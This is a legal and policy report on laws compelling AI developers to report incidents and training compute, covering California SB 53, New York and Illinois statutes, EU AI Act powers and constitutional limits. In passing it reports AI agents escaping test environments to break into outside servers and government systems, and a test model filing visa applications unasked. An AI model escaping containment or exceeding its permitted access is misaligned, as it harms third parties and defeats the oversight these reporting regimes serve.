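# Mandatory data collection from private AI developers: legal powers, incident and compute reporting, and the quality of what is reported

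## What governments ask AI developers to report, and why

Mandatory data collection from AI developers legally requires companies that build advanced AI systems to give a public authority information about those systems, such as the accidents they have caused or the computing power used to train them. Governments have collected such data for decades in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. The practice is very new for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) looked for jurisdictions that had adopted a duty to report AI incidents and found two, China and the European Union.

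Three American states have since followed. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its duties on safety frameworks and outside audits do not begin until 1 January 2028. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties on makers of general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, and its rules for "high-risk" systems apply later. The United States has no federal equivalent. Bills before Congress would require incident reports, but Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, pointed out in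 November 2026 that none had become law.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The state laws apply to a frontier developer, a company that trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). They put heavier duties on a large frontier developer, which is one whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both, which is common in safety research. The statutes are much narrower. The three states require reports of a "critical safety incident" and the EU Act requires reports of a "serious incident", each with its own definition.

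### Why the developers know more, and why they may keep quiet

A developer can observe its model at stages when nobody else can. It has the training logs, the results of pre-release tests, and records of what the model did when the company's own staff used it. After release, the company still tends to hear about problems first. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. The poll covered ordinary consumer products, but someone with a complaint about a chatbot has much the same reason to contact the company that provides it.

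Regulators may need private information even to determine which companies a law covers, because a developer knows its own training compute and outsiders mostly estimate it. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders could verify which developers meet them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that advised California before it legislated, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry: data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes the resulting evidence dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early but may leave the public exposed if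 they wait. On this view, a reporting law is partly a way to gather evidence for later laws.

Companies have several reasons not to supply the information governments ask for. The most obvious is liability, because an incident report is a dated, written statement that something went wrong. In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline. The same week, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks carried out by its agents. Company lawyers probably connected the two. Wei and Heim report that legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the most common reasons people and companies in other industries give for not reporting. They also cite research suggesting that firms that fear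 litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. This is arguably worse than withholding a report, because governments cannot later obtain information that was never recorded.

Competition can also discourage developers from reporting incidents. To explain an incident properly, a developer may have to describe training data or safeguards that its rivals would like to know about. The developer that files a report also bears the embarrassment, even though the lessons mostly benefit other companies and the public.

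Some developers publish a good deal voluntarily. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in AGORA's online archive of AI laws. It wrote that the major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. This finding is only an assertion, but it is consistent with what Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the research literature, that the industry had no settled norms about what to disclose.

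### Four kinds of collection

The most familiar kind of collection is the *event report*, which a company files when something goes wrong. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The weakness of event reports is that their absence is ambiguous. A company that files none for a year may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or decided they did not qualify.

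A *periodic return* is due on a set date whether or not anything has happened, so it is easy to see when one is missing. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the same office, every three months, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This return is rather loose, because the statute prescribes no format or figures and a developer can switch to another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. Davis Polk notes that in New York the Department of Financial Services has to agree to a different schedule. The California governor's panel has proposed a return closer to the conventional kind, in which developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

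In a *one-off information demand*, an official asks a particular company for specific information. For example, the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to give the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access to its outside auditor's report on request. The developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the request may yield little beyond the redacted copy it has to send them anyway. A one-off demand can get more detail than a standard form, but the official has to know what to ask for.

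In a *statistical survey*, an agency asks all the firms in a population, or a sample of them, the same questions to describe the population rather than judge any one firm. Since 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI, as part of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The state laws do not set up an equivalent survey of the firms that build AI.

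### Three purposes that pull the design apart

Governments collect these facts to enforce rules, to learn how to prevent similar incidents, or to produce statistics. One report may not serve all three purposes, even if it is a good one. Suppose an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's server, and nobody is hurt. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes.

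An enforcement agency needs to know which company and model were involved, when staff found out, and when they told anyone. It has to prove that a particular company breached a duty, so the duty must be compulsory and have clear limits. Such duties can apparently change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, though Wei and Heim offer it only as a possibility.

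Someone trying to prevent the next break-in needs different information: what permissions the agent had, which warnings staff overlooked, and whether a similar break-in had nearly happened before. Much of that is embarrassing and some of it could be evidence of negligence, so people will report it candidly only if they believe they won't be punished for honesty. Reports of near misses also help with prevention. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, so a system limited to major harm would have missed more than 99% of them. The ratio may be different for AI, but the state laws do set a high threshold for reporting. In September 2026 California's governor asked for proposals to extend the reporting duty to loss-of-control events. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill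 Switch”* (2026), the governor's example was the Hugging Face attack, named for a company that hosts AI models.

A statistician can publish without naming the company and has little use for an account of each incident. Statisticians need every developer to answer, including those with nothing to report, and to use the same definition. They also need a denominator for each count, such as the hours that agents were running. Without these, a careful company that reports ten break-ins looks worse than a careless one that reports none. Analysts can allow for missing reports if they know how many are missing. One study, for example, estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Wei and Heim have no such figure for AI.

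Full coverage also requires a list of the developers that should be reporting. New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement giving their ownership and contact details, and the Illinois agency must publish the names of those that have filed. Davis Polk notes that California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

Wei and Heim say that systems built for both accountability (their word for enforcement) and learning are rare in practice, because the two goals usually call for opposite design choices. Companies will stop filing voluntary reports if the regulator that receives them can fine them for the contents. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, but the states have mostly built a single system for both goals. In the Illinois text, critical safety incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, the only official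 who can sue for penalties under the act. The agency must then turn the same reports into anonymised totals for the legislature. A similar duty to publish totals begins in California on 1 January 2027.

The single system can reasonably be defended. The Illinois text penalises a developer for failing to report an incident, not simply for having one, which appears to favour honest reporting. But the same section also penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and an honest report may well show that it did. Other law, including the kind behind the suit against OpenAI, can also make a developer liable for the incident itself.

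### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim used the literature on nine safety-critical industries to identify seven choices that anyone designing an incident reporting system has to make. These are listed below, along with where SB 53 seems to fall on each. The SB 53 placements are interpretations of the statute, since Wei and Heim finished their paper before it passed.

| Dimension | Options | California SB 53 |
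|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Mainly accountability, with yearly totals that may help learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; to a company, a private database or an agency | Frontier developers and members of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, plus security breaches that cause death or injury |
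| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event | Mostly harm events; some deception by a model counts without injury |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential: exempt from public records requests |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government, anonymised yearly totals |

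"Level of risk materialization" means how far a risk has progressed from hazard to harm. A hazard is a capability or condition that could cause harm, such as a model's skill at writing malicious code. It becomes a hazardous situation once the model is in an environment where that skill could do damage. Events, either near misses or actual harm, can occur only after that. Testers can find a hazard before any event occurs, whereas near misses are discovered only through use.

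These choices tend to be linked. A mandatory duty usually covers severe harm and requires reports to a regulator. Near-miss reporting is more often voluntary, and safety researchers agree that it should not lead to punishment. A designer who makes near-miss reporting compulsory therefore has to reconsider anonymity and what officials may do with the reports. Wei and Heim checked 30 academic and policy papers on AI incident reporting against their list of seven dimensions and found that only three discussed them all. Of the 30, 21 did not specify whether reporters would be anonymous and 18 whether reporting would be mandatory.

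Wei and Heim made the list for event reports, and it only partly fits other kinds of data collection. For example, a compute figure in a periodic return has no level of risk materialization. The list also doesn't include statistics among its policy goals, and it has no separate entry for the level of computing power or revenue above which a developer must report at all. Bommasani and colleagues give such thresholds their own principle, calling them often imperfect but necessary. They advise governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures, not only its numerical cutoff, as the technology changes.

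## The power to compel a private firm to answer

Compellability is the extent to which the law can force a person or body to supply information, with a sanction for refusing. A compulsory power has six parts: a statute that grants it, a recipient who has to answer, a description of the information, a deadline, a sanction, and recognised grounds for refusal. If any of these is missing, an official can still request the information, and companies often provide it, but the law does not compel them to.

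A power to compel answers needs each of these parts. Without a statute, no court has anything to enforce. If the demand doesn't specify who must answer, each developer can assume it applies to someone else. If the description is vague, the company decides what to send, and if there is no deadline, a company that hasn't answered is not yet in breach. Without a sanction, compliance depends on goodwill or fear of bad publicity. Grounds for refusal protect the company, but defining them also helps the agency, because judges generally enforce a demand only within limits. Until those limits are settled, the company's lawyers can withhold whatever they think the law protects, and the agency has to bargain for it.

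Article 91 of the EU AI Act has all six parts, though the fines are set out in Article 101. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents that the act requires it to draw up, or for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider "shall supply" the information, and it remains responsible if its lawyers send incomplete or misleading answers. The grounds for refusal are mostly implicit. A provider can object that the Commission does not need the information to assess compliance, and it can contest a fine in court.

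### The White House statement of October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. President Trump had announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force earlier that month. It responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The Polish radio station RMF24, in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, reported that the duty applied to every company developing AI and required immediate reporting.

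That gives the statement a recipient, though a very broad one, and a rough deadline, but no definition precise enough to tell a company which events to report. Both outlets noted that it specified no penalties, and neither mentioned a statute. The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate late notification (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting that week. In an interview the same month, Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Those laws can make a company pay for harm, but they generally do not require it to tell the White House about a model error such as filling in the wrong form.

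On 4 November another vice chair, Emil Michael, promised that within a week or two the government would set out all the laws that apply to AI labs, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Officials had told companies about three weeks earlier that they had to report.

On this evidence the statement is a request, although a company might be unwise to ignore it. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the loss of a contract in a dispute over military use of its models. A government with such leverage can get answers without a statute. But the leverage depends on how much each company wants from the administration, so the data collected this way are unlikely to be comparable across companies.

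### SB 53 and the missing penalty

California's SB 53 requires every "frontier developer", whatever its revenue, to report incidents, in a section reproduced by Counsel Stack, and there is a form and a deadline for doing so. But the penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies only to "a large frontier developer". Such a developer can be penalized if it fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue.

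A start-up can raise enough money to train a frontier model while having too little revenue to count as large. If it fails to report a critical safety incident, the act provides no fine. The attorney general could perhaps use California's unfair competition law, which lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, but penalties under that law are normally capped at $2,500 per violation, so these firms face little penalty for not reporting. New York's RAISE Act has the same gap. National Law Review lists incident reporting among the duties of frontier developers generally, while the main civil penalties apply to large ones.

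Legislators in California and New York lowered the maximum penalties before the laws were final. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's legislature first passed a version that allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). The final figures are $1 million and $3 million. After notice and a hearing, New York can also charge $1,000 a day for certain failures to file or for false information in a filing. The state may act against large developers that never register, although a spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers, a payments news site, how that would work.

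For a developer just above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest companies it is a much smaller share. The maximum applies to each violation, so a company that hid ten incidents might face it ten times, but California's penalty section does not define what counts as one violation.

SB 53 could also make federal guidance enforceable by penalty. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet it violates the California act. The October statement contains too little to qualify, but a proper federal reporting standard might, even without legislation from Congress.

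### Powers that already exist

Four older or broader powers could apply to AI developers without a new incident reporting law, but the penalties for refusing to comply vary widely.

| Power | Who can use it | Penalty for not answering | Use on AI developers by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests since August 2026 |
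| US Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president, usually through the Commerce Department | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal | Reports from January 2024, under an order that President Trump repealed a year later |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Federal Trade Commission | A daily penalty ($100 in the statute, now higher with inflation) and a court order to comply | Orders to five companies in 2024 and seven in 2025 |
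| US census law | Census Bureau | Up to $500 for a business that refuses | General business surveys only |

The Commission could not enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set, on safety, covered protection against theft of a model by people or by AI, the access developers give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later told Polish television that this set went to about ten companies and that a second set, on copyright and training data, went to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad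 sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv had reported that the copyright requests went to more than 30.

The Commission also used the power after the break-ins by AI agents in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This account comes from Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the account is right, it shows what compulsion adds, because a company that volunteers documents chooses which ones to send.

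It is less clear whether a company could safely have ignored the August letters. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Only a formal decision creates a duty to reply. Article 91 does not make this distinction and obliges the provider to supply the information. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's commentary, therefore treats these requests as binding and says optional requests exist only under a separate regime for certain AI systems.

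Euractiv, however, described a two-step process in which the Commission sends a second request if a company ignores the first, and can fine the company only if it ignores both. Article 91 gives this reading some support, because it requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information but does not require it to mention the fine for failing to reply. A company that ignored the first letter could argue that the Commission had not warned it of a fine. The Commission loses little by sending a second request, so a court may never have to decide whether one is enough.

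Before the European Commission can fine a provider, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings, and to let the provider see the documents cited in those findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In the meantime, the Commission may still be able to get information that the provider refuses to give, because its *Article 92* page describes a power to evaluate the model directly. The implementing regulation allows access to source code and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and access at every level that the provider's own employees have.

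The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the American president wide control over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or other means, as needed to administer the act. It expressly covers studies of the country's industrial base. President Biden relied on the act in a 2023 executive order, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring certain developers to report safety test results and other information, including details about computing power. The department would not reveal which companies had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024).

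Critics could fairly object that the act concerns the supply of goods for defence, and that the results of a chatbot's safety tests have little to do with supply. The government answers that it must know what the most capable models can do and how secure they are to judge whether industry can support national defence. That argument seems reasonable for a model's skill at hacking or weapons design, but strained for most other harms. No court ruled on the argument before President Trump repealed the order. The repeal ended the reporting duty but did not change section 705, so a president could revive the duty with a new order as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

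Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, order companies to answer specific written questions even if it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. It can require the answers under oath. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships in AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain how they test, monitor and govern potential harms, according to *AI Litigation, Enforcement, And Compliance Risk* (Hopkins, 2025). The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The commission could therefore turn at least part of the October statement into a legal demand by voting to send orders to the main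 developers. Its questions would have to fit its remit, which covers a chatbot harming a child more clearly than an AI agent attacking a government server.

The commission has also used section 6(b) to compile statistics. In the 1970s its Line of Business programme required several hundred large manufacturers to report sales, costs and profits separately for each type of product. Many sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978.

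Mandatory statistical surveys are the most routine of these powers. American businesses must answer the economic census, held every five years, and several other Census Bureau surveys. Britain has a similar power under a 1947 act. AI developers answer these surveys as ordinary companies, on matters such as revenue and payroll. As of late 2026, there was no known compulsory survey of training runs or AI incidents, and the bureau's question about AI use was part of a voluntary survey. The fine for not responding is small, but that would not prevent an agency from asking. But a statistical agency cannot pass an individual company's answers to an enforcement agency, so this power suits only one of the three purposes for which governments want the data.

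### Relevance and burden

American law gives a company little room to object that an agency sending it a long questionnaire is fishing for violations. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The producers argued that the Commission could not demand the reports without a reason to think they had disobeyed. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, not too indefinite, and reasonably relevant.

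A company can also object to the cost of complying, but later courts have generally required it to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its normal business. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would struggle to show this for a quarterly form, but would have a better case against a demand for every log its agents produced in a year.

The closest European dispute is over whether the Commission has the authority to ask about testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that if an agent escaped during that stage, no duty applied, so there is no compliance to assess and Article 91 gives the Commission no right to ask. But the act also obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The timing of the tests may matter too, since a company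 can go on testing a model after its release. If the Commission could not ask when the tests took place, it could not know whether the exemption applied, which is a fairly good argument for letting it ask at least that much.

### Self-incrimination

An AI agent's break-in might be a crime, and the developer's report might be the main evidence of it. Unlike an individual, a corporation in the United States cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment to stay silent. The Supreme Court reached that result in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), reasoning that a state creates a corporation and keeps a right to inspect how the corporation uses its powers. In the same case, the Court also rejected a subpoena for a vast quantity of one company's correspondence as unreasonably broad.

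An employee who holds the records might try to avoid this rule by claiming a personal privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that claim from a man who was the president and sole shareholder of his companies. He had to hand over the records, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them. An engineer can still refuse to give self-incriminating oral testimony. If a company has kept records, regulators can therefore get more from them than from interviews.

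EU law partly protects companies from having to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not compel answers that amount to admitting one. Nobody has yet tested the rule under the AI Act, but a court would probably apply it, since the Commission again both questions companies and prosecutes them. If so, the Commission could ask when an agent left its test environment and which warnings staff received, but could not require the company to explain how it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. This limit would matter little for the design of a reporting form, because dates and logs are more useful than admissions and much easier to compare.

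### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle in the United States. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and required the attorney general to publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state views on contested political questions. AI developers could argue that a report on "catastrophic risk" makes them do the same.

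The state can reply that an incident report consists of facts and goes to an agency in confidence. Confidentiality matters because much of the harm in compelled speech comes from having to deliver someone else's message to the public. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted similar reasoning in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), when an investment firm objected to reporting its holdings to the securities regulator. Government could hardly collect taxes or supervise banks if it could not require confidential factual reports.

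Confidentiality alone may not make a reporting duty constitutional. Three weeks before the *X Corp.* ruling, the Ninth Circuit blocked another California duty in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). The law behind it required online businesses to assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The court found that the duty probably violated the First Amendment because it required businesses to give opinions on the harmfulness of speech, even though the assessments were exempt from public release.

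The cases suggest that the type of question matters at least as much as the audience. California's incident form requires little beyond plain facts. SB 53's quarterly returns, which summarize how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, involve much more opinion and are therefore more exposed to challenge. Still, assessing the risk that an agent will break into a power company is far less a matter of opinion than defining hate speech. Such challenges have political backing. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment.

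### Trade secrets

The law gives some protection to developers that fear losing secrets to rivals. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property and that the government may have to pay if it destroys one. Monsanto had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Disclosing the data it submitted while the statute promised confidentiality could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms.

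The case limits what an agency can do with a company's secrets far more than it limits the agency's power to collect them. An agency that promises confidentiality and keeps its promise has not taken the company's property. The remedy for a broken promise is normally compensation, so the risk of one does not entitle the company to refuse to hand over the information. But a state cannot always avoid a takings claim by announcing harsh terms in advance. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit ingredient lists, which the state might publish. The court did not accept that companies gave up their rights in the recipes by selling cigarettes in Massachusetts.

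The EU's implementing regulation gives more detail about who may see which documents. In fine proceedings, the company under investigation receives documents with business secrets removed, and normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full versions. Anyone who volunteers documents for the proceedings is taken to agree to that access.

### The Paperwork Reduction Act

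Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an American federal agency must invite public comment and then get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it can put identical questions to ten or more persons outside the government. This usually takes six to nine months. If the form does not display a valid approval number, the agency cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it.

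The Federal Trade Commission sent its AI orders to five companies and then seven, both below the threshold of ten. An agency that questions all or most frontier developers may not be able to stay below it, because government regulations presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry involve ten or more persons, even if the industry is smaller. Investigations of particular companies are exempt, so an agency looking into one break-in does not have to wait. The act does not bind states or the EU. Courts have tended to reject the missing-number defence where Congress wrote the reporting duty into a statute, so a federal incident law that set out the duty in its own text would be much harder to resist than an agency's questionnaire.

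### Developers based elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, and National Law Review notes that companies headquartered elsewhere are not exempt. A state can enforce such a rule only if its courts have jurisdiction over the company, which they generally do if the company serves customers in the state and the claim relates to that business. The law must also respect the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce.

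A state may generally set conditions for its own market even if producers elsewhere have to change what they do, so long as it does not favour local firms. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pork that Californians eat. Filing reports is a lighter burden than rebuilding a pig farm, and the ruling weakened the argument a developer could make that New York is in effect regulating a laboratory in San Francisco.

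A state's legal reach is weakest over a model that nobody outside the company uses. If a developer trains a model in Texas and only its staff there run it, New York has no sale on which to impose conditions. It may have no connection to the model at all, unless the model's agents escape and reach a computer in the state. California is better placed because several leading developers have their headquarters there.

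The EU also relies on access to its market to compel foreign companies to answer. The AI Act covers providers that offer general-purpose models in the EU wherever they are based, and generally requires those outside to appoint a representative inside, who can be made to answer an Article 91 request. Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission sent its questions to Chinese companies, among others. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and Chinese law restricts giving data to foreign enforcement authorities. Mondaq's commentary notes that the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. This threat is weaker against a developer that offers its model as a free download, because copies already on European computers would keep working.

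## How public agencies are compelled, and why it differs

Public agencies also hold information about AI, because they buy and adapt models and use them to help decide who gets a benefit or how closely to supervise someone on parole. A government seeking this information can rarely threaten an agency with the fines it would use on a company, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. British statistics law shows the difference most clearly, because a single statute sets out what happens when the same official body asks a ministry, a local council or a company for information.

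### The British statistics powers

The UK's *Digital Economy Act 2017* added sections 45B to 45G to the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. They let the Statistics Board, whose executive arm is the Office for National Statistics, obtain information it needs for its work. The last of them came fully into force on 1 May 2018, according to the notes to *Power to require disclosure by undertakings*.

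If a ministry held the records, the Board would use section 45B, which covers Crown bodies (roughly, ministries and the agencies that act for them). The section gives the Board a "right of access", which it exercises by sending a notice with its reasons and a deadline. The ministry must reply in writing, either giving a date for handing over the information or refusing and explaining why. If it refuses, ignores the notice, or agrees and then makes no reasonable effort, the only further step the section allows is for the Board to lay the request and any reply before Parliament, or before the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislature for devolved bodies.

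Public authorities outside the Crown, such as local councils, have less choice. Under section 45C, they must comply with a notice unless doing so might prejudice national security or would break certain other laws, such as those on data protection.

Section 45D puts almost the same duty on "undertakings", meaning businesses and charities. It leaves out small and micro businesses, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or assets below a set limit. A developer with 40 staff and little revenue could fall outside the power, even if it had spent heavily on computing.

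Section 45F makes it a criminal offence to disobey a 45C or 45D notice without a reasonable excuse, or to knowingly or recklessly answer one with false information. The penalty is a fine, and a director or manager who agreed to the offence is also guilty. The offence does not apply to section 45B.

These powers cover only information the recipient already holds. The Board could ask a developer for its log of failures, but it could not make the developer run a test or start keeping a log. The Board can also require a company or council to consult it before changing how it collects or stores the data, because a change in record-keeping can be mistaken for a change in what the statistics measure.

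### Why the state does not fine itself

As passed, the 2007 act has the Board exercise its functions "on behalf of the Crown" (UK Parliament, 2007), so a request under section 45B is made by one part of the Crown to another. A prosecution would have the Crown on both sides, and any fine would move money from one public account to another.

These reasons don't fully explain which public bodies can be fined. A fine on a council also comes out of public money, yet section 45F allows it. Section 45B also covers the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which are not ministries, perhaps because they answer to Parliament under their own arrangements. Britain also fines ministries under other laws. In 2023 the Information Commissioner fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 for exposing details of Afghans seeking relocation. The year before, he had said he would use such fines sparingly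 because they take money from public services. The EU AI Act lets each member state decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies.

A more convincing reason is that fining a department hurts the wrong people. A company's owners lose money when it is fined and can press its managers to comply, but a minister loses nothing personally when a department pays. Having to explain a refusal to a parliamentary committee or the press can damage a minister's reputation, and section 45B gives the Board a way to bring that about.

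Political exposure works only if someone in the legislature cares, and the Board may hesitate to embarrass a ministry whose cooperation it will need next year. It also works best against an open refusal, because a ministry that answers on time but omits half of its systems gives the Board nothing obviously embarrassing to report.

### Federal direction, states and grants

American federal agencies answer to the president, so the White House can order them to report without threatening a fine. The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to list their uses of AI each year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also reviews their budgets, decides what the list contains.

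OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list an AI use in their inventories whether they built or bought the system, and to list it if in doubt. They may declare 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, as a group. An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice on its website, so that it can be distinguished from an agency that has failed to report.

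The exemptions are large, though. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file. Other agencies leave out most basic and applied research, and AI that is part of a national security system. They may also withhold from the public version anything exempt under freedom of information law, but they may not withhold information to avoid embarrassment.

The federal government has much less power over the states. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers, because Congress may not force state officials to administer a federal programme. The government had cited laws requiring states to send it information, such as reports of missing children. The majority said those laws raised a different issue, and Justice O'Connor noted in a separate opinion that the Court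 had not decided whether purely ministerial reporting duties were valid.

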